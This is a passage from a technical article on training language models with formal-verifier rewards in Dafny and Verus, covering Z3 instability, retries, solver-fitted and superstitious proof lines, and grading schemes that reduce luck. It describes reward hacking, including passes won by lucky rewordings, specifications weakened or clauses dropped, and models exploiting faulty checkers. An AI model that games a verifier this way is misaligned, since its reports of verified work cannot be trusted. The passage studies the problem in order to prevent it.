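| Average reward with fresh seeds | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the two verdicts are independent, a randomly chosen seed reverses the order in this way 3% of the time, puts the texts in the right order 63% of the time, and gives them the same verdict the remaining 34% of the time. A fixed seed is therefore more likely to favour the robust text than the fragile one. But if it gets the order wrong, it does so every time the model writes those texts, and more training reinforces the mistake.

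Fresh seeds add variation to the rewards, but some of it cancels out in the update. If the model writes the same text eight times and six copies pass, GRPO gives each accepted copy an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one −1.73. Because the texts are identical, these advantages apply to the same tokens and sum to zero, apart from the effect of GRPO's limits on update size. With a fixed seed, all eight copies receive the same verdict, and there is no update either.

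Rerunning the solver with new seeds also misses some instability, since Mariposa exposed many unstable queries only by shuffling their assertions or renaming their symbols. A proof can therefore pass with every seed tested and still fail when the model renames a variable.

A fixed seed does less harm than the comparison of two texts suggests, because language models sample their answers. The same proof idea appears with different variable names, assertion orders and small additions, and each version receives its own verdict. If 90% of one idea's versions pass and 30% of another's do, the parts that all versions of an idea share receive about the same average reward as they would with fresh seeds. With 100 independent versions, the first idea's observed acceptance rate would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

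This averaging has limits. Models don't choose wordings at random and may use the same variable names almost every time. Training also tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, so there may be less variety to average over later. If a feature the answers share causes the solver to succeed or fail, variety elsewhere won't remove its effect, and the model may learn a habit specific to that solver.

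### Retries as new draws

A system that lets the model try again gives it another way to benefit from varied wording. If a correct program has a pass rate of 30% and the model submits five equivalent versions with independent verdicts, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.7^5\approx 83\%$$

The chance rises quickly even for very unstable proofs:

| Pass rate of one version | One try | Five tries | Twenty tries |
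|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | Nearly 100% |

Retries reduce the number of correct programs that get no reward for a proof, but they also bring the average reward for fragile proofs closer to that for robust ones. With one try, a proof with a 90% pass rate earns three times as much on average as one with a 30% pass rate. With five tries, it earns only about 20% more.

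Reducing the reward for later attempts preserves more of this difference. If each attempt after the first multiplies the reward by 0.75, as in Tan's run with up to four attempts, the average reward is 0.97 for a pass rate of 90% and 0.58 for 30%. Without the reduction, the averages would be about 1.00 and 0.76.

Renaming local variables or reordering independent clauses doesn't change a program's logic, but it may change the solver's verdict, so such an edit can serve as a new draw. The audit that Ma and colleagues use accepts these edits because they leave the specification unchanged. The edits also avoid the resubmission penalty and the cache, which apply only to identical text.

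If the renamed version passes, training reinforces the renaming too, because every token the model wrote in the episode receives the same advantage. Ma and colleagues chose this over separate credit for each turn because per-turn credit slightly rewarded unproductive turns, and the model learned to pad its episodes with them. With a single score per episode, however, an edit that passes by luck receives the same credit as a real repair.

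The 83% figure assumes that the verdicts are independent, but small edits don't guarantee this. The solver may run almost the same search on two versions that differ only in a variable's name. Rewording also doesn't help if the proof lacks a hint that the solver needs, as in the episode from Ma and colleagues where all 18 submissions failed.

Nearly all the verified programs in Tan's logs passed on the first attempt, so there is little sign of success through repeated draws. Retries mattered more for Ma and colleagues, whose model recovered from about half of its failed first submissions late in training. The model received error messages, so it probably made real repairs in many of these cases, but the success rate alone doesn't show which recoveries were repairs and which were lucky rewordings. Comparing the pass rates of the first and last versions would, because only a repair should raise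 the pass rate much.

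## Could a model learn to please the solver instead of proving the program?

Over a training run, rewarding lucky rewordings could teach a model habits that suit the solver. Some of these habits would be good proof technique, some would work only with one solver version or seed, and others would have no effect.

### Three lines in one program

This Dafny program, constructed for illustration, adds up the elements of an array and ends with one line of each kind:

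```
ghost function Sum(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0 else Sum(s[..|s|-1]) + s[|s|-1]
}

method Total(a: array<int>) returns (t: int)
  ensures t == Sum(a[..])
{
  t := 0;
  var n := 0;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= n <= a.Length
    invariant t == Sum(a[..n])
  {
    assert a[..n+1][..n] == a[..n];
    t := t + a[n];
    n := n + 1;
  }
  assert 0 <= n;               // superstitious
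  assert a[..n] == a[..];      // robust hint
  ghost var spare := n + 1;    // solver-fitted
}
```

Here `a[..n]` means the first n elements and `a[..]` the whole array. After the loop, `t` is the sum of the first n elements, and n equals the array's length. The assertion marked as a robust hint prompts the solver to compare `a[..n]` with `a[..]`, as a similar line did in one of the episodes from Ma and colleagues. This should help regardless of the names, order or seed.

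Nothing uses the variable `spare`, but suppose Z3 finds the proof under the training seed only when this line is present. This is hypothetical for `Total`, though an unused variable did change the verdict on Dafny's `add` function. Under other seeds, the line would be as likely to prevent the proof as to enable it.

The line `assert 0 <= n` repeats part of an invariant. It is a superstitious pattern if deleting it never changes the verdict and the model writes it only because earlier accepted programs contained it.

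A reader can't reliably tell the three apart by looking at them. Deleting each line and measuring the pass rate again would distinguish them, as these invented figures show:

| Version of `Total` | Verdict under the training seed | Pass rate over mutants | Pass rate on another Z3 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | Accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Without the robust hint | Rejected | 5% | 5% |
| Without the solver-fitted line | Rejected | 95% | 95% |
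| Without the superstitious line | Accepted | 95% | 95% |

A line can also be tuned to one solver version instead of one seed. It would then raise the pass rate over mutants on the version used in training, but not on another version.

### How training could turn such lines into habits

Because training reinforces every token of an accepted program, a useless line can become more likely if it tends to come before a useful one. Suppose the model adds the robust hint 80% of the time after writing the useless line `assert 0 <= n`, but 20% of the time otherwise. If programs pass 90% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, programs with the useless line pass 76% of the time and those without it 34%. Training then makes the useless line more likely, even with a perfectly stable solver. Once the model always adds the hint, the useless line stops becoming more likely, but nothing removes it.

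The order of the lines matters because a language model writes from left to right. If the useless line came after the hint, programs that already contained the hint would pass equally often with or without it, so the line would gain nothing on average.

Even rewards unrelated to the answer can strengthen a model's existing habits. Gupta and Joshi review a 2025 experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gain largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

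One explanation is that GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability. In Tan's run with repeated attempts, an update stopped raising a token's probability once it reached 1.28 times its old value, and stopped lowering it at 0.8 times. A token at 80% can therefore rise to 100% but stops falling at 64%, while a token at 1% stops rising at 1.28%. Under random rewards, these limits could favour whatever the model already does often, which in Qwen's case was to reason in the style of code.

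Researchers disagree about this explanation. Some suspect that Qwen had seen the test, because it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. Others calculate that the effect of the limits is too small and report gains on models outside the Qwen family. If the limits do contribute, random flips in a verifier's verdicts would mostly strengthen proof idioms the model already uses and rarely create new ones.

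A checker's errors can teach a model new behaviour when they depend on an answer's wording. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic tests from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). When the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a correct checker. When a phrase earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

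The Chinese answers are the closest parallel to what a model might learn from spurious failures. The model's answers stayed correct but moved to a form that the checker would accept.

Gupta and Joshi report another result that shows how rewriting answers can expose such habits. Researchers used GRPO to train a model against a learned scorer of reasoning steps, then found that rephrasing the model's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward. A learned scorer is very different from Z3, but Mariposa's mutants make the same kind of test possible for proofs.

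### What model-written proofs contain

Language models often write more proof text than the verifier needs. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 849 proof tasks from Rust systems that people had verified with Verus. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as a coding agent, solved 688 of them. Its proofs for these tasks had a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human experts. It wrote 17 lines to prove one fact about sequences, but Verus needed only the line that brings in a library lemma.

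The Verus guide gives a more extreme example. Sonnet 4.5 proved a lemma by contradiction, with three cases, although Verus accepts the lemma with an empty proof. According to the guide, models don't always predict correctly what the solver can do without help, and they add unnecessary "safety" assertions.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) measured excess annotation in Dafny. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together annotated 108 of 110 programs, using the verifier's error messages to revise their attempts. The results were 63.2% longer than the manually annotated versions. A tool then removed pieces of the generated text one at a time, restoring any piece whose removal made verification fail or take longer. This deleted 58% of the annotation lines and reduced the excess length to 10.6%.

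Faria and colleagues attribute the length to patches that accumulate over rounds of repair. The model adds text until the program passes, then stops, so failed patches can remain. When the model received no error messages, its passing programs were only 7.9% longer than the manual versions. But it solved just 57.3% of the tasks this way, presumably the easier ones, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of repair.

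None of these three sources trained a model on verdicts, so the surplus text doesn't show what a model learns from a verifier reward. People also leave unnecessary text in their proofs. Bai and colleagues could delete 55% of the assertions in four Verus projects. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 58% for Dafny, because their tool removes only assertions, while the Dafny figure covers all kinds of annotation.

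As in those projects, a line that a tool can delete without breaking the proof may still make the proof more robust, so some of the models' "safety" assertions may do the same.

There is less evidence from trained models. Yan and colleagues' Dafny models wrote no comments after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning, about 2% of their programs contained comments, which either broke the syntax or came after the finished program. One was a note that the program prints "Hello World!". Comments never reach the solver, so they can't have helped a proof. Training may have reinforced them by coincidence, but it also included a bonus for varied output, which could explain them equally well.

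Tan logged the answers to five validation tasks throughout his first run and found that they soon converged on short, nearly fixed templates. He links this to weak specifications and to the partial reward for programs that build. The templates show that training can settle quickly on a form that earns reward, so they aren't evidence that the model adapted to Z3.

A pass-or-fail score can't show whether a model understood a proof, so Xie and Wang tested for understanding in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026). They converted Z3's proofs of 150 small Verus programs into readable steps, removed some or all of the steps, and asked ten models to restore them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 71.6% when a tenth of the proof blocks were missing and 17.2% when all were missing. They conclude that the models rely on nearby proof text instead of working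 out the argument themselves.

Their test requires more than verification does, since the expanded proofs had on average 6.5 times as many lines as the originals, which Verus had already accepted. A low score supports the suspicion that models copy familiar patterns, which is how a superstitious line would spread from one program to another, but it doesn't show that a model's accepted proofs pass by luck.

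### Why the habits may stay weak

If a line is unrelated to the verdict, its lucky and unlucky results should roughly cancel out. Suppose the line appears in half of a model's programs and 95% of programs pass either way. Among 1,000 programs, the pass rates with and without the line would typically differ by about 1.4 percentage points by chance. Among 100,000, they would differ by about 0.14 points. Tan's first run made roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier, although few individual lines would appear in half of all programs.

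The cancellation is less complete when the model changes as it learns. If a line becomes common by luck early in training, fewer programs without it remain for comparison, and the line may never disappear. GRPO's usual penalty on drift from the starting model would limit this. Yan and colleagues used the penalty, but Tan's run with repeated attempts did not.

Length penalties could discourage useless text, but those in current use are probably too lenient. Tan's penalty began at 5,120 tokens, so it could hardly have caused the model's average response to shrink during training from about 220 tokens to 130 or fewer. Part of that decline may come from the nearly empty edits the model often made after a failed attempt, so shorter responses aren't clear evidence of tidier proofs.

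Penalties for extra attempts discourage repeated rewording, but they also reward anything that makes the first attempt more likely to succeed, including an assertion added just in case.

Unnecessary annotations can make a proof fail, because the verifier must prove every invariant and assertion, even those that the rest of the proof doesn't need. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) includes a tool that removes unnecessary invariants from model-written programs. This tool, a check against changes to the code and a library of proof hints together raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's success rate on DafnyBench by 16 percentage points, to 86%. Training would tend to discourage unnecessary annotations that make proofs fail, so those that remain would mostly be harmless.

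Writing proofs to suit the solver is often good engineering, and experts do it deliberately, as vWasm's developers did. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) presents a ten-step workflow for the coding agent Claude Code that combines solver measurements with human review, and notes that developers must organise a proof so that the solver can handle it. Of Faria and colleagues' Dafny programs, 56% needed helper assertions or lemmas. Many of these followed recurring patterns, such as stating the full contents of an array before testing a result, so the repair prompt included a catalogue of the patterns.

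Sonnet 4.5 also showed a preference for explicit lemmas, which might make its proofs more stable. In one of the projects that Yang and colleagues tested, human developers had used Verus's special mode for nonlinear arithmetic in 11 tasks where the model did not. The model failed four of these and solved the other seven with lemmas from the standard library. Yang and colleagues see this as a weakness in nonlinear reasoning. But explicit lemmas also leave less to the solver's heuristics, so the seven successful proofs may be more stable than the human ones, though nobody has measured their pass rates.

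On present evidence, models trained with verifier rewards seem most likely to learn robust hints, because these raise the pass rate whatever the wording. Redundant text is common in model-written proofs, but in these studies much of it appears without any training on verdicts. It is not known whether trained models also learn habits fitted to the solver.

### What would be lost

If the verifier and solver are sound, an accepted program meets its stated specification even if its proof includes steps that serve no purpose or is tuned to one version of Z3. The harm from such proofs comes later or affects qualities that the specification doesn't mention. By contrast, a model that cheats by weakening the specification or adding an unchecked assumption may get a wrong program accepted.

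A solver upgrade could break many solver-fitted proofs at once, because they would share patterns from the same model. *KVerus* (2026) presents a system that writes Verus proofs for large Rust projects, and it lists adapting to new versions of Verus among the needs of practical proof generation. In one project, the system verified 23 functions with 1,387 lines of proof, or about 60 lines per function. Anyone repairing such a proof after an upgrade must first find out which lines it depends on.

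A model could also write the proofs again. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best system averaged 7.2 minutes per task, so 23 functions of similar difficulty would take under three hours. Hard proofs can be expensive, and the Verus guide reports that a single function may cost a few hundred dollars, sometimes without yielding a complete proof.

Surplus text also makes proofs harder to read, because readers assume each line has a purpose. Faria and colleagues' tool needed only 1.4 seconds for each line it removed, which means much of this harm can be repaired quickly. But removing every line that one solver run doesn't need could also remove lines that keep the pass rate high, leaving a proof that is easier to read but more likely to break.

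A model might also avoid good designs that are hard to verify. In Faria and colleagues' tests, the combined models failed on two programs, a prime factorization and a fast method for computing powers, whose manual solutions needed 10 and 4 lemmas. Suppose a training task asks for the power function but leaves the algorithm open. Repeated multiplication is easier to verify, but for an exponent of one million it takes about a million multiplications, compared with at most 40 or so for the fast method. Both programs meet the specification and earn the same reward.

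Under the Verus guide, a model cheats if it changes existing code to make it easier to verify. When the model writes the code itself, there is no original to compare it with, so an audit would find nothing wrong. In a related form of avoidance, the models that Yan and colleagues trained to write specifications left out clauses that Dafny couldn't prove.

Benchmarks can hide all these problems. A benchmark that runs one version of Z3 counts a solver-fitted proof as a full success, which favours models trained on that version. According to *AutoVerus* (2024), 26.9% of the proof tasks in DafnyBench need no annotations, so a model can pass them with any harmless text. Yan and colleagues became suspicious of DafnyBench when fine-tuning alone lifted their small models above much larger commercial ones, which is partly why they built DafnyComp.

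### An experiment that would decide the question

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks with the same version of Z3. Z3 would use one fixed seed to check the first copy's proofs and a new seed for every check of the second copy's proofs. Because reinforcement learning runs vary, researchers would need to repeat each run several times. The fixed seed should not be 0, Dafny's default, since many of the proofs in the model's original training data probably passed under that seed.

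The researchers would then give both copies and the untrained model a set of new tasks. They would check every submission under the fixed seed, under 60 mutants, and on a Z3 version not used in training. Z3 5.0 would be a good choice if training used an earlier version, because it changes how the solver limits chains of instances.

A test of whether a model has learned to please the solver would have to recheck rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. Programs selected because they passed once will, on average, do worse when rechecked, even if the model has learned nothing about the solver's seed. If the solver is sound, a program that passes in any equivalent form is correct, so the test can cover every submission that passes at least one check.

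Next, the researchers would delete each annotation in turn and measure the pass rate again. For 500 programs with ten annotations each, 60 mutants and two Z3 versions, this takes 600,000 checks per model. Faria and colleagues report an average of 9.7 seconds per check, including timeouts, so the total is about 1,600 hours of verifier time, which can be split across many machines. Two assertions may each make the other unnecessary, so the researchers should also delete all the apparently useless lines together.

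The unseen version of Z3 may simply be worse at such queries. To rule that out, the researchers could train another pair of models on that version and test them on the original.

| Result | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| Pass rates are similar across seeds, mutants and Z3 versions, and most deletions lower them | Robust hints |
| The fixed-seed model passes more often under its training seed than under others, while the fresh-seed model shows no such gap | Habits fitted to a seed |
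| Models pass more often on the Z3 version used in their own training, whichever version that was | Habits fitted to a solver version |
| Annotations that never affect the pass rate make up a growing share of the text during training | Superstitious patterns |
| That share stays the same or falls | No new superstition; the surplus text was there before training |

Several of these results could occur together. The seed comparison needs the least computation and could detect a small gap. With 2,000 correct submissions and pass rates near 95%, a difference of about one percentage point between the training seed and the average of the other seeds would be distinguishable from chance.

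## Grading proofs so that luck counts for less

The proposed experiment rechecks proofs after training. A training system could also recheck them while it computes rewards, by running the verifier on several mutants of each program and combining the verdicts. The measures below are proposals, except where a named system already uses them.

### Any, all or the average

Suppose the verifier checks each correct program three times, with independent results. The system could accept the program if any check passes, if most do, or only if all do. It could also use the share of checks that pass as the reward.

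| Rule | True pass rate 5% | True pass rate 50% | True pass rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Any of three passes | 14% | 88% | 99.99% |
| Most of three pass | 0.7% | 50% | 99% |
| All three pass | 0.01% | 13% | 86% |
| Average of three (mean reward) | 5% | 50% | 95% |

With a sound solver, a wrong program fails every check, so accepting a program if any check passes removes many spurious failures without letting in wrong programs. A solver bug that only some seeds trigger would be an exception, because each extra check is another chance to trigger it. But this rule also rewards luck, since a proof that passes half the time gets, on average, nearly 88% of the reward of one that passes 95% of the time.

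Requiring all three checks to pass widens that gap to a factor of seven. But it also fails one in seven correct programs with a 95% pass rate, compared with one in twenty under a single check.

Averaging the results of three checks gives the same expected reward as one check but with less noise. For a proof with a 50% pass rate, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Reducing it to 0.10 would take 25 checks.

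GRPO complicates the choice because it rescales rewards within each group. If seven correct answers pass all three checks and the eighth passes two, the averages are 1 and 0.67, yet the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65. Averaging over more checks also makes such groups more common. If each check of a correct program independently has a 2% chance of failing, 15% of solved groups contain a failure with one check per answer, and 38% do with three. With averaging, more of the training updates therefore go toward stability, even when the differences are small.

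One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe. The answer that passed two of three checks then has an advantage of −0.29, while a wrong answer in its place would have −0.88, so an unstable proof is still penalized, but less than a wrong one.

Accepting any pass has the opposite effect on solved groups. If the 2% failures are scattered across tasks, fewer than one solved group in 10,000 would still contain a rejection. If they instead come from 4% of tasks, each with a 50% pass rate, the rule helps much less, and the number of groups with mixed verdicts among 900 solved tasks falls only from 36 to 24.

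Ma and colleagues already use a form of this rule when they score the better of two versions of a program, the model's own and the proof specialist's. The specialist returned 47.5% of programs unchanged, so the solver had no new version to check. Another 7.3% came back changed and passed verification.

A system can also apply the rule to each query instead of the whole program. If every query has been proved in at least one form, the program is correct, even if no single run proved them all. A program with ten queries, each with an independent pass rate of 70%, passes a single run 3% of the time and at least one of three runs 8% of the time. If the system gives each query up to three tries, the program passes 76% of the time. Retrying only the failed queries also takes less computation than rerunning the whole program. But a very fragile proof then earns almost as much reward as a robust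 one.

### Which copies to check

Checking the same text three times with a fixed seed adds no information, because the solver repeats the same search. Changing only the seed is a weak test, because the instability of many queries appears only under renaming or reordering. A model trained on reseeded checks could still learn proofs that depend on particular names or a particular order.

A grader can add renaming and reordering to random seed changes without more solver runs. Dafny's `measure-complexity` already combines all three changes in each run, whereas testing them separately would triple the number of runs. A combined test doesn't show which change broke the proof, but the reward can be computed without that information.

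Preparing the copies usually takes little time. Amrollahi and colleagues shuffled and renamed 16,622 queries from program verification projects, ten times each, and preparing a copy never exceeded their 60-second limit.

The choice of mutants affects what the model learns. Shuffling may scatter background axioms that a verifier always puts first, so a proof can lose reward for a weakness that users would rarely encounter. No mutant of a query reproduces the effect of an unused variable in the source program. The checks should include the unmodified query, since that is what a user will run.

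### What 200,000 checks would cost

Tan's first run made about 200,000 verifier calls, or 25,000 groups of eight. For an estimate, suppose that no answer passes in 10,000 of these groups, that half the answers pass in another 10,000, and that all pass in the remaining 5,000. At 9.7 seconds per check, the average Faria and colleagues measured for Dafny, the costs are:

| What the system checks | Extra checks | Total verifier time |
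|---|---|---|
| Every answer once | 0 | 540 hours |
| Every answer three times | 400,000 | 1,620 hours |
| Answers in mixed groups, two more times | 160,000 | 970 hours |
| All rejected answers, up to two more times | 240,000 | 1,190 hours |
| Rejected answers in mixed groups, up to two more times | 80,000 | 750 hours |
| Every answer 60 times | 11,800,000 | 32,300 hours |

If each check occupies one processor, a machine with 64 processors needs about 8 hours to check every answer once, 25 hours to check each one three times and three weeks to check each one 60 times. The estimates for rejected answers are probably too low, because failed proofs often run until the time limit.

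Checking each proof three times looks practical for a large run. A training step of Ma and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model takes about an hour. The policy update uses just over half of that and generation about a third, which leaves at most ten minutes or so for computing rewards. However, much of the verification runs during generation, so tripling the checks could add more than twenty minutes to a step unless the system also had more processors.

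Regrading only mixed groups, those with both acceptances and rejections, limits the work to groups that affect training, including solved groups in which a single verdict flipped. If the system accepts any proof that passes when regraded and then applies DAPO's filter, the filter removes most of these solved groups before they can cause an update. How much regrading this approach avoids depends on the stage of training. By a formula Tan gives, 99% of groups of eight are mixed when the model succeeds half the time, 57% when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 8% when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time.

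This shortcut is biased against hard tasks. Suppose a group has one correct answer, which passes a check 50% of the time, and seven wrong ones. Half the time, the correct answer fails its first check, no answer passes, and the system skips the group. If the system checked every rejected answer twice more, it would lose the group only 13% of the time. Verifiers may also reject correct answers to hard tasks more often. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, not based on an SMT solver, that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

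Regrading rejected answers in every group avoids that bias. But the system never rechecks accepted answers, so a lucky pass keeps its full reward. Even if the reward after a rejection is the average of the new checks, a proof with a 50% pass rate earns 1 if it passes the first check and 0.5 on average if it doesn't, for a mean of 0.75. Estimating the pass rate therefore requires rechecking some accepted answers too.

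Regrading only rejected programs can also save little. By the end of Tan's run with repeated attempts, about 67% of validation attempts built and about 10% verified. The solver thus rejected about 85% of the programs that reached it, so regrading only those would save just 15% of the extra checks. Programs that don't build never need a second check, because they don't reach the solver.

Rechecking a random sample takes less computation when only an overall error rate is needed. Cai and colleagues send a random fraction q of rejected mathematics answers to a second checker and divide the number it accepts by q. For proofs, this could mean rechecking a random 10% of 1,000 rejected programs. If two pass, the estimate is 20 spurious failures. The sample gives an overall rate for the model but doesn't correct the other 18 rewards, and it misses correct programs that also fail the second check.

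### Limits and solver versions

Machine load can change verdicts under the time limits that Ma and colleagues use. A resource limit would prevent this. *Some further details on how Darum works* treats running out of resources as equivalent to a timeout but more precise.

But resource counts omit some of the solver's work. If the uncounted work happens inside a theory solver, such as the component for arithmetic, a query can run for minutes while its count barely rises. A system therefore also needs a generous time limit, and it should record which limit stopped the run. Each version of Z3 needs its own resource limit, because counts aren't comparable across versions.

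The counts can reveal fragility even when every check passes. The same DARUM page suggests treating a potential speedup above 1.1 as a warning in normal mode, because small variations there tend either to stay small or to grow abruptly. A reward could deduct a little when the counts vary widely. That would give more information per check than pass or fail, but nobody has validated the threshold for this use, and the deduction could favour simpler algorithms just because they are easier to verify.

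Checking each assertion separately would also reduce variation, but it takes more solver work and makes some proofs fail for lack of context. Ma and colleagues already check obligations in isolation to compute their obligation ratio. They do this to count failures by category, but it may also make the partial credit steadier.

Fixing the verifier's version, as Ma and colleagues do, makes results reproducible but lets the model adapt to that version's quirks. A system could instead rotate through several versions of Z3 while keeping Dafny's version fixed. Every answer in a group should then be checked with the same version or set of versions, or the advantages will partly reflect differences between solver versions. If one version does worse on a task as a whole, subtracting the group's mean then removes much of the effect.

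Rotating Z3 versions makes the reward harder to reproduce, and it can penalize proofs for solver faults that newer versions have fixed. Dafny may also depend on options that an older Z3 lacks. Using a small set of recent, compatible versions would limit these problems. One more version should be kept out of training and used only for testing.

### Refuted, unproved and undecided

Most rejections don't show that a program is wrong, so a log should distinguish a refutation from an "unknown" and from a timeout, which Tan already lists separately. Even "sat" may only mean that an annotation is missing. An input that meets the precondition but makes the program violate its postcondition would be stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues' environment can run programs on chosen inputs, so a similar system could search for such cases. The search would miss errors that appear only on rare inputs, and it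 couldn't test specifications that a computer can't evaluate.

Recording these outcomes separately does no harm as long as they receive the same score. If a timeout carries a smaller penalty than a refutation, a model can reduce its penalty by writing a wrong program that is hard to analyse, for example one that multiplies many variables.

Masking goes further by leaving undecided answers out of both the group's average and the update. Some systems already mask answers cut off for length, and Gupta and Joshi report that this helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. If a verifier accepted seven answers in a group and timed out on the eighth, masking would prevent the timeout from giving a correct program a large negative advantage.

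Masking would also protect a wrong program that times out. Masking every "unknown" would do more damage, because most wrong programs also end in "unknown". In a group with four acceptances and four unknowns, only the acceptances would remain, and the group would provide no signal. It seems better to mask only answers that hit a limit in every check, and to watch whether such answers become more common during training. If some checks pass and others time out, a sound solver has already shown the program correct, so the system can reward it.

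### Caches that recognize a reworded program

Repeated checks reduce the role of luck in one submission, but a model that can resubmit may still gain by renaming a variable and trying again. Ma and colleagues' cache and resubmission penalty don't prevent this, because they apply only to identical text.

A cache could store verdicts under a normalized version of the program, with comments removed, local names standardized and independent clauses sorted. If an edit changed only these things, the cache would return the stored verdict and the resubmission penalty would apply. The audit that Ma and colleagues use already ignores such differences when it compares specifications, but a cache would also have to normalize the code and proof annotations.

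Amrollahi and colleagues suggest that normalizing queries could help systems reuse earlier solver results, but they leave this for future work. Across all their benchmarks, normalization took less than 0.8% of the combined time for normalizing and solving. It averaged 1.3 seconds per query for the Dafny version of Komodo and 5.5 seconds for DICE*, which could be noticeable when checks are short.

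A bigger problem is that reworded copies of a Dafny query still differ after normalization, so a cache that requires an exact match would rarely match them. Accepting near matches would be unsafe, because a one-line difference may be the error in the program. Normalizing the source instead is probably more practical, because a short program has far fewer interchangeable parts than a query with thousands of assertions.

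Neither form of normalization stops a model from adding a redundant assertion to get a new verdict. The system can't ignore assertions, because some are hints that the proof needs.

If a correct program fails its first check, the cache also rejects every reworded copy for as long as the entry lasts. Instead of a single result, the system could store a running pass rate and check one new mutant whenever the program reappears. Rewording would then improve the estimate rather than give another chance at the full reward. The normalized text should be used only as the cache key, since sending it to the solver could make a passing proof fail.

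### What solver repairs and pruning would change

A training system that adopted the repair in Z3 5.0 would probably get far fewer "unknown" answers on unstable queries but almost as many timeouts, so limits and repeated checks would still matter.

Context pruning, which removes facts the proof doesn't need, could help with both kinds of failure. It is convenient to apply in GRPO because the answers in a group share a specification. If one answer passes, the system could recheck the rejected answers with only the background facts its proof used. A proof found this way is also valid for the full query, since it uses only some of that query's assumptions.

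The indication isn't always reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that for about 8% of F* queries, Z3 could not repeat the proof from the facts it had reported as sufficient, usually because a few assertions were missing. An answer that uses a different algorithm may also need different facts. The pruned query should therefore be an additional check, not a replacement. It also doesn't help when every answer in a group fails.

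Some queries stay unstable even when Z3 receives only the reported facts. Pruning and solver repairs also do not supply a missing invariant or strengthen a weak specification.

Computing rewards with pruned queries or a repaired solver can also weaken a model's incentive to keep irrelevant facts out of its proofs. Those proofs may then fail for a user who runs an ordinary verifier with an older Z3. To measure this, researchers would have to recheck the accepted programs with users' own tools.
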